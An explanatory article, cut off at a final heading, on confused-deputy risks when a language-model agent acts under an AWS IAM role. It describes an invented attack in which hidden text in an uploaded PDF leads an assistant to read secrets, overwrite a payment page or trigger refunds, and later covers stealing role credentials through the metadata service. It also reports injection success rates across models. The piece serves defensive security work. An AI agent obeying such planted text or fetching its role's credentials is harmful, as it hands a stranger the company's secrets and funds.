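# Confused-deputy risks when a language model acts under a cloud IAM role, and the limits of least privilege

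## What is a confused deputy, and how do cloud roles grant authority?

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone gets to use its authority for them when they lack that authority themselves. An ordinary request is enough if it names something that the program may access but the requester may not. The program doesn't have to malfunction, nor does the requester have to steal a password.

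The problem dates from the shared computers of the 1970s. It matters again because of agents, which are programs that carry out tool calls chosen by a language model. A tool call is a structured request that names a function and its arguments. Many companies run agents on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure. On AWS, an agent works under a role, a cloud identity with attached permissions that a program takes on temporarily. The role may allow the agent to read files, fetch passwords or start other services. How the agent uses those permissions depends on the text the model reads, some of which may come from people who have no rights in the account.

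The usual advice is to give the agent as few permissions as possible. How much that helps depends on what went wrong in the first confused deputy case and on what a cloud platform checks before carrying out a request.

### Hardy's compiler

The case that gave the problem its name happened around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy calls his account in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) "nearly true", with inessential details changed. Tymshare kept a compiler, the program that translates source code into something a machine can run, in a system directory named SYSX. Users could name a file when running the compiler, and it would write debugging output there.

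Later the staff wanted to know which features of the language people used, so they altered the compiler to collect statistics and write them to a file named STAT, also in SYSX. To let it write there, they gave it a "home files license", which allowed a program to write files in its own home directory. But SYSX also held the billing records, in a file named BILL. A user learned this name and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler requested that the operating system open that file for writing. The operating system allowed the request because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

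The access check worked as designed. It confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write to the file, but did not test whether the user who had chosen the file's name was also allowed to, and the compiler had no way to request that test.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse file names in SYSX, but the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote the debugging code, and a person with rights in that directory might legitimately want output there. It could refuse to write to BILL, but other files were sensitive too, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever another one was added. The debugging code was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became wrong when the staff gave the compiler a licence for a different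 purpose, and to notice this they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler had the rights of the user who ran it and, through its licence, rights over SYSX. Its programmers meant it to use the licence for the statistics and the user's rights for the debugging output, but a request to open a file could not specify which to use. Permission of this sort is called ambient authority. It applies to whatever a program does, without the program specifying which permission it means to use or for whom.

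Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler "switch hats" by declaring whether it was opening a file under its own licence or under its user's rights. Under the user's rights, a request for BILL would correctly fail. But the fix grew because some applications needed more than two hats and files were not the only things that had permissions, and the changes reached into many parts of the system. The rules for opening a file had already been getting longer, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they took fourteen "ands" and "ors".

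He concluded that a name should be passed together with the authority to use it. A reference that combines the two is a capability, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder had already defined in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter's right to the object named in it. With capabilities, the compiler would use its own ticket for STAT to write the statistics, and a ticket supplied by the user to write the debugging output. A user with no right to write BILL would have no ticket for it to supply, and typing the name wouldn't work because the compiler would no longer open files by name.

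Ordinary operating systems have something close to this. University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, give the example of a file descriptor, the number a running program uses to refer to an open file. A launcher program with limited rights can open the debugging file itself and pass the descriptor to the compiler, which then needs no permission of its own for that file.

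Hardy had a commercial interest in capabilities as senior architect at Key Logic, whose operating system, KeyKOS, used them throughout. His account of the fault does not depend on any product, however. He reports, without figures, that capability systems turned out small and fast. He also warns that systems that added capabilities to ordinary permission lists sometimes got more of the drawbacks of both than of the benefits.

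### Least privilege, and what it would have saved

Saltzer and Schroeder's paper is also the classic source for least privilege, the sixth of its eight design principles. They write that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reproduces the page for a university course in computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for the principle is that it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of programs to audit when a question of misuse comes up.

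Least privilege would have helped at Tymshare. The compiler needed to write only one file in SYSX, STAT, but had permission to write them all. If it had had permission only for STAT, its request to open BILL would have failed and the billing records would have survived. But writing STAT was part of the compiler's job, so least privilege could not remove that permission, and a user who typed STAT as the name of the debugging file would still have overwritten the statistics. Hardy notes in a parenthesis that anyone who tries to solve the problem without capabilities should remember that STAT needs protection too.

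Some specialists go further and deny that least privilege has anything to do with the matter. When Miller (2026), in *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, posted a chatbot's explanation of the problem to a mailing list on capabilities, Alan Karp, a member of the list who works with others on the safety of AI agents, objected that least privilege solves other problems. People keep assuming, he wrote, that the deputy has a bug which makes it reach for the wrong resource. He offers a definition instead: a confused deputy "uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else". Jonathan Shapiro, replying to him, added that the deputy cannot tie the permission it means to use to the resource in question. (As Miller then pointed out, this is true of systems without capabilities.)

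On Karp's definition, narrowing a deputy's permissions leaves it just as confused but limits the damage the confusion can do. With narrower permissions, Tymshare would have lost some figures on language features instead of its billing records.

### How AWS decides a request

On AWS, identity and access management (IAM) determines which identity may perform which action on which resource. It first assembles the facts of the request, called the request context, which AWS's *Processing the request context* describes. The principal is the identity that sent the request. The action is the operation, such as reading a file. The resource is what the principal wants to act on, and an Amazon Resource Name (ARN) identifies each resource. The context can also include other circumstances, such as the account on whose behalf a service is acting, and an administrator can add a condition that makes a permission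 depend on them.

Administrators write their rules in policies. Here is a short, made-up policy for a role that looks things up in product manuals. The manuals are stored in a bucket, a container for files in S3, AWS's storage service.

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    { "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-manuals/*" },
    { "Effect": "Deny",
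      "Action": "s3:*",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-manuals/drafts/*" }
  ]
}
```

The first statement lets the role read any file in the bucket. The second forbids every storage action on the files under "drafts". The policy doesn't name a principal because the administrator attaches it to the role, which makes the role the principal.

AWS (2025) gives the rule for combining such statements in *How AWS enforcement code logic evaluates requests to allow or deny access*. AWS denies every request by default, except those of the account's root user, the all-powerful identity that comes with the account. For a request to succeed, some policy must explicitly allow it. An explicit deny in any policy that applies beats every allow. If the invented policy is the only one in play, four requests from the role come out like this:

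| Request | Matching statements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the printer manual | The allow | Success |
| Read a draft manual | The allow and the deny | Refusal, because a deny beats an allow |
| Overwrite the printer manual | None | Refusal by default |
| Read a file in another bucket | None | Refusal by default |

Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles is to refuse access by default. They argue that a mistake in a system of explicit permissions tends to refuse access, which someone soon notices, whereas a mistake in a system of prohibitions tends to allow access without anyone noticing.

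A resource can also have its own policy. Within one account, an allow in either the role's policies or the resource's policy is usually enough to grant access, as AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* explains. An administrator can use other kinds of policy, such as permission boundaries and session policies, to limit what the role's policies allow.

IAM has the same separation that caused the problem at Tymshare. A request names its resource in plain text, and AWS checks separately whether the principal may use it. So anyone who can influence the name a program sends can direct how the program uses its permissions, within the limits the policies set. AWS does not consider the reason for the request unless someone has expressed it as a policy condition.

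### Roles and temporary credentials

A program can prove its identity to AWS with a permanent access key, but then somebody has to store the key, often in the program's code. AWS (2026) recommends roles because they let services connect with temporary credentials instead. A role has permissions, set out in policies like the one above, that determine what it may do, and a trust policy that lists which principals may take it on, or "assume" it. When a listed principal asks to assume the role, AWS issues temporary credentials, and the program makes its requests as the role until the credentials expire.

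An execution role is the role under which a hosted agent, function or code sandbox calls other cloud services. Google Cloud uses service accounts for this purpose, and Azure uses managed identities. In both of those clouds, a "role" is a set of permissions that an administrator grants to such an identity.

AWS has begun to offer default permissions for execution roles. On 12 August 2026 AWS (2026) announced the general availability of role manager, which creates roles automatically when a customer sets up certain services in the console. According to *Create roles automatically with role manager*, it grants only the actions needed for a defined task, but grants broad access for open-ended work, such as running the customer's own code. A new function on Lambda, AWS's service for running short pieces of code, gets a policy named PowerUserAccess, which gives access to AWS services generally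 but does not let the function manage IAM, the organisation or the account settings. AWS explains on its security blog that it cannot know beforehand which services a customer's code will call, and tells customers to narrow such roles before production.

Role manager is off by default in most accounts but on by default in those that customers open through what AWS calls its new experience. The broad template extends beyond Lambda, and five of the eight services listed in AWS's *Overview of role templates* share it. None of this is specific to language models, but an agent with general-purpose tools is the kind of program whose calls nobody can list in advance.

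### The confused deputy that clouds already recognise

Cloud providers know one form of Hardy's problem well, in which a company that serves many customers uses one customer's role on behalf of another. AWS, in *The confused deputy problem*, explains it with an invented vendor, Example Corp, that monitors its customers' cloud spending. Alice, a customer, creates a role in her account, writes a trust policy that names Example Corp's account, and sends Example Corp the role's ARN. Example Corp assumes the role and reads her spending. Then Bob signs up and gives Example Corp the ARN of Alice's role as if it were his own. An ARN is not a secret, so he may have seen or guessed it. When Example Corp asks to assume the role for Bob, AWS issues the credentials because the trust policy names Example Corp. Bob now has access to Alice's account through Example Corp, much as the user at Tymshare gained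 access to BILL.

An external ID solves this problem. Example Corp assigns each customer an identifier, say 12345 for Alice and 67890 for Bob, and always sends the identifier of the customer it is working for. Alice adds a condition to her trust policy that requires 12345. If Bob supplies her ARN, Example Corp sends 67890 and the request fails. Example Corp has to control the identifiers, because a customer who could choose his own could choose Alice's. An AWS post on the purpose of the external ID describes it as a way for whoever assumes the role to assert the circumstances in which they are operating. Tymshare's hat-switching call did the same job, and both mechanisms depend on the deputy's own code to assert the right circumstances every time.

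AWS's own services can also be deputies. CloudTrail, which logs activity in an account, can write those logs to a storage bucket in a different account if the bucket's owner adds a policy that allows it. If the policy sets no other conditions, CloudTrail can write to the bucket no matter who set up the logging. A stranger who knows the bucket's name can then set up logging in his own account and name that bucket as the destination, and CloudTrail will use its access to write his logs there.

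When an AWS service makes a request of this kind, AWS includes the account and the resource for which the service is acting, and a policy can test them. The condition `aws:SourceAccount` restricts the service to acting for a given account, and `aws:SourceArn` restricts it to acting for a given resource, such as one CloudTrail log configuration. Two broader conditions do the same for an organisation or a branch of one.

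The same conditions appear in the roles of hosted agents. *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* gives the trust policy that an agent's execution role must have on AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents. The policy allows only the AgentCore service to assume the role, and only if two conditions are met. The source account must be the customer's, and the source ARN must match a pattern that covers AgentCore resources in one region of that account. If a stranger tried to run an agent from his own account under this role, AgentCore's request would carry the stranger's account number, and AWS would refuse it.

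The pattern ends in a wildcard, so it does not distinguish between agents in the same account and region. In its security advice for AgentCore, AWS therefore tells customers to use the full ARN of the specific runtime when they know it. This matters when a company runs a public-facing agent with few permissions alongside an internal agent with many.

These conditions work well against the attack AWS designed them to stop. They check which account, and at best which agent, the service is assuming the role for. They don't detect someone who controls neither and only writes a document that the agent will read, because the agent still belongs to the right customer, runs in the right account and has assumed the right role.

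### The agent loop

AWS offers a ready-made program for running agents, which it calls a harness. Its *Security and access controls* explains that each session runs in its own small virtual machine and shares no files with other sessions. The harness assumes an IAM role that the customer owns, and the agent then acts under that role. The isolation keeps sessions from interfering with one another, but it doesn't change what the role permits the code inside to do.

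AWS's sample permissions for an AgentCore execution role cover little beyond running the agent. They let the role fetch the agent's software image, write logs and performance data, obtain access tokens and call language models. The customer has to add permissions if the agent's tools need to use this role to read the customer's files, or to send messages or query a database through AWS.

The agent then works in a loop:

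1. Ordinary code puts together a body of text. It contains the developer's instructions, a description of the available tools, the user's message and any material the agent has fetched so far.
2. The code sends this text to the language model.
3. The model returns either an answer for the user or a proposed tool call, such as a request to read a certain file.
4. If it is a tool call, the code runs the function. Where the function uses an AWS service, the code sends a request under the role's temporary credentials, and AWS decides it by the rules described above.
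5. The code adds the result to the text and goes back to the second step, until the model produces an answer or the code reaches some limit.

The model only produces text, and the code around it holds the role's credentials. But unless the developer has put a check between the third step and the fourth, the model's text determines which tool the code runs and with which arguments, and the request that reaches AWS looks the same whatever prompted it. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that checking every access requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request. AWS correctly identifies the source as the agent's role, just as Tymshare's operating system correctly identified the compiler.

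An agent is harder to reason about than the Tymshare compiler was. A user's input entered the compiler's privileged request at one known point, the name of the debugging file, and a programmer could have found that point and reasoned about it. In an agent, anything in the assembled text can affect which tool the agent calls and every argument it passes. That text includes whatever the tools returned, such as web pages, tickets, logs and other people's documents. If the author of one of these has planted instructions in it, which is called indirect prompt injection, that author may have chosen the name in the agent's next request.

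## How can planted text make a model misuse its role?

In an invented example, a company runs a support assistant on AWS. Customers upload PDFs to a storage bucket, mostly invoices, contracts and fault descriptions. When a support worker picks one and asks for a summary, the assistant reads the PDF, writes the summary to a second bucket and files a ticket for the responsible team. It files tickets through one function, which needs one secret, the key to the ticketing system. The assistant fetches that key and passes it to the function.

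The assistant runs the agent loop described above. Its developers gave the model tools for using storage, fetching secrets and invoking functions, and each tool acts on whatever resource name the model supplies. They wrote the role in a hurry, and it allows every storage action, secret read and function invocation in the account, which holds 40 buckets, 120 secrets and 60 functions. The job requires only two of those buckets, one secret and one function.

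### From a PDF to an approved request

Suppose a customer uploads an invoice with an extra paragraph, in white type on a white page, so that a person who opens the file sees nothing odd. The customer wrote the paragraph for the program that will summarise the invoice, and it asks for one more step before the summary. This customer has no identity in the company's AWS account and no way to talk to the assistant directly. Events then run as follows:

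1. A support clerk asks the assistant to summarise the invoice.
2. The code fetches the file and adds its contents, hidden paragraph included, to the text it sends to the model. The developer's instructions and the clerk's message are in the same text.
3. The model returns a tool call. If it has taken the paragraph for an instruction, the call is the one the customer wanted, with the name the customer chose.
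4. The code runs the tool, which sends a request to AWS under the role's temporary credentials.
5. AWS finds a policy that allows the action on that resource, finds none that denies it, and carries out the request.
6. The code adds the result to the text, and the model goes on to write the summary. The clerk gets what he asked for.

The attack can fail at the third step, because the model may ignore the planted paragraph, and the best current models usually do. Nothing in this design stops the attack after that step. The harm depends on which permission the planted text gets the model to use.

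| What the planted text asks for | Permission used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The password of the billing database | `secretsmanager:GetSecretValue` | The password enters the model's text and may end up in the summary or the ticket |
| New bank details on the company's payment page, which sits in a third bucket | `s3:PutObject` | AWS replaces the page, and other customers pay the wrong account |
| A run of the function that issues refunds | `lambda:InvokeFunction` | The function runs and pays out |

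After the assistant reads the secret, the password is in its working text, but the customer still needs a way to get it out, such as a summary that the company sends back to him. The storage write does harm as soon as AWS replaces the file, so nothing has to get back to the customer.

A function on AWS runs under its own execution role, so the assistant can affect the payments system by invoking the refund function, even if the assistant's own role has no access to that system. The function is then a second deputy, because the caller is authorized to invoke it and it can't detect that a customer's invoice prompted the request.

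The customer may have to guess some names, but ones like "billing-database-password" are not hard to guess. The customer doesn't need to guess storage names, because the role allows "every storage action", which includes listing the buckets and their contents.

### The clerk and the customer

A user can misuse this assistant without planting any text. A clerk who is curious about salaries can ask it to summarise the payroll file, which sits in one of the other 38 buckets. The role can read that file even though the clerk isn't allowed to, so the assistant may well provide the summary.

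In a contrasting case, a finance manager who is entitled to the billing database's password asks the assistant to summarize the doctored invoice, and the planted paragraph makes the assistant fetch the password. Although the manager had the right to see the password, the request for it came from the attacker, who had no rights at all.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give a formal condition that separates these cases. Write *R* for the set of permitted pairs, so that (*a*, *b*) is in *R* if *a* may access *b*. When an agent accesses a target for an authenticated user, they count it as a confused deputy attack if

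(user, target) ∉ *R* and (agent, target) ∈ *R*.

In the paper's own example, an employee who can't access the personnel database asks for everyone's salaries from an agent that can. The clerk's case meets the same condition because (clerk, payroll file) is not in *R* but (assistant, payroll file) is.

Under the formula, the manager's case does not count as a confused deputy, because the pair (manager, password) is in *R* and the first half of the condition is therefore false. But the customer who wrote the paragraph, a stranger, has directed the assistant to a secret, and the formula has no term for that customer.

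Siu and colleagues cover that second case under a separate definition, for indirect prompt injection, which also has two conditions. At least one source of the instructions that led to the action must be unauthenticated, and the action must not serve the task the user set. The second condition is needed because agents often should act on outside text. If a user asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website, the agent should follow the line "bake at 350°F" even though a stranger wrote it. A request for the billing password does not help summarize an invoice, so the manager's case meets both conditions.

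Both cases are confused deputies in the broader sense of a program induced to use its authority for someone who lacks it. Replacing "user" in the formula with "whoever wrote the instruction that led to the action" could cover both with a single condition. That person is the clerk in the first case and the customer in the second, and neither has the right in question. But finding out who wrote the instruction is difficult. Siu and colleagues assume a function that identifies which inputs acted as instructions. They call it an oracle, meaning that it specifies what one would need to know but not how to learn it, and they note that real systems would have to infer the answer from the workings of a neural network.

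The two cases need different fixes because a different person lacks the permission in each. If the assistant checked the requesting employee's own rights before every access, it would stop the clerk, but the customer would still succeed whenever that employee was the manager. A perfect filter for planted text would stop the customer but not the clerk, whose request contains none.

Planted text can also change the details of an action the user wanted, and it is unclear whether this counts as a violation. Siu and colleagues describe a recipe page with a line that selects a particular payment card for the groceries. They call this a violation because only the user should choose the card. But under their final formula, an outside instruction is not a violation if the resulting action serves the user's task, and buying the groceries does. They don't reconcile the two. A similar case for the support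 assistant would be a line in the invoice that gets the ticket marked urgent. The formula would not count this as a violation, because the employee wanted a ticket.

### What Hardy's compiler did not have to cope with

Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing file because a user supplied the file's name. The planted invoice works by the same fault, and one might expect the same repairs to work. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, argue that a language model makes the problem different in kind. They call a deputy stochastic when all of the following are true:

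- **Delegated authority.** It holds authority over more resources than the request in front of it requires, and it selects which to use.
- **Non-deterministic selection.** Its selection comes from a process with no guarantee of correctness, so the same input may lead to different uses of its authority.
- **Channel confusion.** Instructions and data reach it through a single channel, so anyone who can place text where it reads can compete with the person it works for.

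The compiler had only the first of these. It always wrote to the same file when given the same file name, and it received that name separately from the source code. The support assistant is like a compiler that could redirect its output because of a sentence in the user's source code, on some runs but not others.

The single channel makes it hard to get the model to act carefully. The developers can add a line that tells it to fetch no secret except the ticketing key, but this line goes into the same text as the invoice and competes with whatever the customer wrote. Testing cannot rule out failure either because, as Baig and colleagues point out, a run of passed trials only puts a limit on the failure rate. An agent that fails 0.3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 trials in a test, and that assumes the attacks in the trials resemble the ones it will meet later.

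Baig and colleagues go further and write that the single channel also defeats Hardy's own remedy, a ticket that names a resource and carries the authority to use it. This seems too strong. It is true of an agent that holds many tickets and lets the model choose among them, since planted text can sway that choice. But an agent that holds only a ticket for one invoice has no other ticket to misuse, whatever the invoice contains. Baig and colleagues' own proposal similarly takes the choice of resource away from the model altogether.

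Their argument about the size of the damage is stronger. If the service checks only that the caller is entitled to the resource it names, one successful injection can reach everything the caller is entitled to, however small the task. Each time someone asks the support assistant for a summary, an injection could therefore reach all 40 buckets, 120 secrets and 60 functions.

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned against the common comparison of prompt injection with SQL injection, an older problem that security engineers know how to solve. In an SQL injection, someone types a fragment of SQL, the language programs use to query databases, into a field on a web page. The site pastes the fragment into a query, and the database runs it as if the site's own programmers had written it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it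 may be worse)* explains that engineers could fix this because a database treats instructions and data differently. A parameterised query sends the instruction and the values separately, so the database can never interpret a value as an instruction, whatever it contains.

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and makes no inherent distinction between the parts of that text. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where an applicant hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to prioritize the recruiter's instructions, but David C regards these as attempts to add a distinction that the technology inherently lacks.

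He proposes that engineers treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", and thinks they may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection. They can, however, make it rarer and limit its effects. When judging those effects, he says, they should assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests, the job may not suit a language model.

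The safeguards cloud providers developed against confused deputies in their own services don't help here. Any check of an external ID or source account passes when the support assistant's session begins, and the customer's paragraph takes effect only later, inside that legitimate session. A condition can only test facts that AWS has about a request, and those don't include who wrote a sentence in a PDF. Baig and colleagues describe the same outcome in services that check which customer's data a caller may read, where the check runs correctly and passes.

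### How often planted text succeeds

This matters only if the model follows the planted instructions. How often it does depends on the model, the kind of task, and most of all how hard the attacker tries.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences, some against prompt injection and the others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get round the model's rules. Most of the inventors had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but many had tested against static attacks, a fixed list of texts already known to work on some model. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, in which an automated program or a person tries a text, sees how close it came, revises it to beat the particular defence, and tries again. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences.

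The difference between static and adaptive attacks was clearest when both were run on the same tasks in AgentDojo, a public test bed of everyday jobs for agents, such as handling email and files. One defence tested there marks off sections of the text so that the model can tell which to trust, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Static attacks got past these defences as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injection, static attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks 96%. Adaptive attacks also got past filters that screen text for planted instructions, succeeding more than 90% of the time against three of the four and 71% against the fourth.

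Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with over 500 human participants. On a selection of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

These percentages count attacks that succeeded after a long search with plenty of computing power, so they don't give the chance that any one doctored invoice will work. When the attackers targeted the filters, they could also see the filter's confidence score for each attempt. A customer of the support assistant would see little more than the summary, and perhaps not even that. The researchers say they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, and did not study how hard it was. The results are therefore strong evidence against relying on any of the twelve defences, but we can't infer much from them about what an ordinary attacker would achieve.

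Newer models resist prompt injection much better, at least in the tests that their developers publish in system cards, the reports that accompany a model's release. The more useful cards show how the attack success rate grows with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on this Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. By July 2026 the figures were far lower. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a success rate of 0.2% for one attempt against Claude Opus 5 and 2.0% within 15, down from 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. According to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), that test used 1,130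 different attacks in 28 scenarios.

The newest figures come from a public tracker of safety tests that Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the best and worst results for prompt injection and places Anthropic's models close behind the leaders. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a result for a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

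| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts | Published in |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic's system card, July 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | The same |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | The same |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | The same |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% | The same |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 2.3% | Gray Swan's tracker, December 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 2.5% | The same |
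| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64.7% | The same |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | 94.3% | The same |

Comparing the July rows with the December ones is risky, because the changelog for Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* mentions a version 2.0 of the injection benchmark, so the attacks may well have changed in between. But within December, the figures vary about fortyfold across models. A company that runs its assistant on an open-weight model, which anybody can download and host, should not assume that the figures for the leading closed models apply to it.

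The tracker is also not wholly separate from the system cards, since Anthropic uses a Gray Swan benchmark in its own. Gray Swan (2026) says that it pays for its public tests itself and keeps editorial control of them, but that it also runs private evaluations for AI laboratories. In its latest public contest, in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. The rate for individual models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%. Gray Swan's contests mix jailbreaks with injections, so these figures are only a rough guide to how often a planted PDF would succeed.

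The same model can also look safe in one test and weak in another. On the benchmark above, 0.5% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8. In a coding environment, the rate was 7.03% with Gray Swan's adaptive attack tool, as VentureBeat reports from the model's system card. Extra safeguards around the model lowered that to 2.09%. The gap between tests was even wider for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. According to VentureBeat, 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment all failed, but when the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and 200 attempts 78.6%.

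Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI rated the model 99.99% robust against direct injection, where the hostile instruction comes from the user, and 97.13% robust against indirect injection. An agent that reads strangers' documents is exposed to indirect injection because those documents can contain hostile instructions.

A reported attack success rate of zero deserves particular suspicion. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, with safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. The Space Lab puts the rate without safeguards at 3.70%. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger attacked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in a mode that had a 0.00% attack success rate in a 72-scenario test commissioned by the company.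 *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that he succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time, on a small sample.

Research on much smaller models had similar results. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes agents that researchers had retrained to check every action against the user's request. Ready-made attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their texts over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks, which the researchers had chosen because they were easy to attack. OpenAI says in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models have saturated the commonly used tests, meaning that the scores are too good to reveal much, and that it has trained a model to invent new attacks.

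### A thousand invoices

Even the low rates are uncomfortable for the support assistant, because an upload costs the customer almost nothing and he can send as many as he likes. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds and *n* the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At Opus 4.8's single-attempt success rate in the July comparison, *p* = 0.5%, the probability that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. The probability passes 50% after about 140 attempts. At the 0.2% that Anthropic reports for Opus 5, it would still be about 86% over 1,000 attempts.

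Attempts are independent if each has the same chance of success whatever happened to the others. The published figures suggest that they are not independent. At 0.5% per attempt, the formula predicts a 7.2% success rate within 15 attempts, but the reported rate was 5.5%. The gap grows with the number of attempts. For Opus 4.5, at 4.7% per attempt, the formula predicts about 99% within 100 attempts, but the reported rate was 63%.

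A likely reason is that a benchmark's rate is an average over easy and hard scenarios. If an attack works 1% of the time in half of all deployments and never in the other half, the average is still 0.5%. But after 1,000 attempts against each deployment, the attacker has broken into nearly all of the first half and none of the second, or about 50% overall instead of 99.3%. The company that runs the support assistant can't easily tell which half its deployment is in.

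The formula can also underestimate the risk, because it gives the thousandth invoice the same chance of success as the first. The attackers in Nasr and colleagues' study succeeded largely because they learned from their failures. How much a customer can learn depends on what the company shows him. If it sends him the summary, he can see whether the model used any part of his paragraph and reword the next one. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine their texts this way, and advises companies to watch for failed tool calls, which may be the first sign of an attack.

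## What changes when the role's credentials come within reach?

A customer who has the role's temporary credentials can send requests from his own computer, and AWS will normally accept them as the assistant's. He is then free of the limits on the attacks described so far, in which he had to work through the assistant. In those attacks, the model had to act on each hidden paragraph, it could call only the tools its developers gave it, and anything it read stayed in its working text until something sent it out.

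An attacker who uses the tools to read the company's secrets needs a successful injection and a way to send data out of the system for every batch. If he steals the role's credentials, he needs both only once. From then on, an ordinary script can read all 120 secrets, and AWS sends them straight to him. He can also make calls that no tool offers. The storage tool can only list, read and write files, but the role allows every storage action, so he can delete the contents of all 40 buckets.

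The assistant's safeguards also no longer help. An instruction to fetch only the ticketing key, a filter that screens uploaded documents and a check on each tool call all work inside or around the agent. The thief's requests never go through the agent, so only the rules AWS enforces still apply to them.

### How a machine gets its credentials

A program on a cloud machine can get its role's temporary credentials from a metadata service, a local web address that provides them to code running there. AWS's software libraries fetch the credentials automatically, so a developer may never notice the service. EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines, has had a metadata service for years, and AgentCore has a close copy in each of its small virtual machines.

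The service doesn't check which program requests the credentials, or why. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that "any code or actor running inside the VM" can get them, whichever network mode the customer has chosen.

An outsider can't open the metadata address directly, because it works only from inside the machine. But the agent may have a web-fetching tool that runs there and opens any address the model supplies. If planted text gets the model to supply the metadata address, the tool fetches the credentials and adds them to the model's input as if they were a web page. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery. It is another case of Hardy's problem, with the tool as the deputy, because the tool's authority comes from its position on the machine while the attacker chooses the address. Zenity Labs, a security company, found that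 a single prompt could extract credentials from an AgentCore agent this way, according to SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access*.

In a code sandbox, the model can reach the credentials without a forged request. The sandbox runs the model's code on the machine, and that code can open the local address like any other program there.

### What the second version of the service stops

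The first version of the metadata service answers any plain request to read its address. The second version requires a program to obtain a session token with a different type of request, then include that token in a header on each request for credentials. A simple fetching tool can only read what is at a given address, so the forged request fails. The request could still succeed if the tool lets the model choose the request type and headers.

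*Cracks in the Bedrock* (Hadad, 2026), a report from Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, says that AgentCore's metadata service originally did not require a token. Unit 42 told AWS in November 2025, and AWS changed the defaults on 14 February 2026. According to Unit 42, newly deployed agents now accept only the second version of the service, which requires a token, and customers can switch off the first version on older agents. AWS documents the setting in *RuntimeMetadataConfiguration*. The browser and code interpreter tools accept both versions by default, though apparently only in accounts that used AgentCore before the change.

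The metadata service's version hardly matters for a code interpreter, since code that can send one type of request can send the other. Unit 42 says the first version only makes stealing the credentials simpler in that setting. In a sandbox test published on haitmg.pl, the service refused a request without a token but answered a request for a token.

A web page open in a browser can't obtain the token, because browsers block pages from sending that type of request to another site unless that site allows it. But software that drives the browser from outside can rewrite requests after they leave the page, and BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* shows that this is enough to read the credentials.

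### Borrowing an interpreter's role

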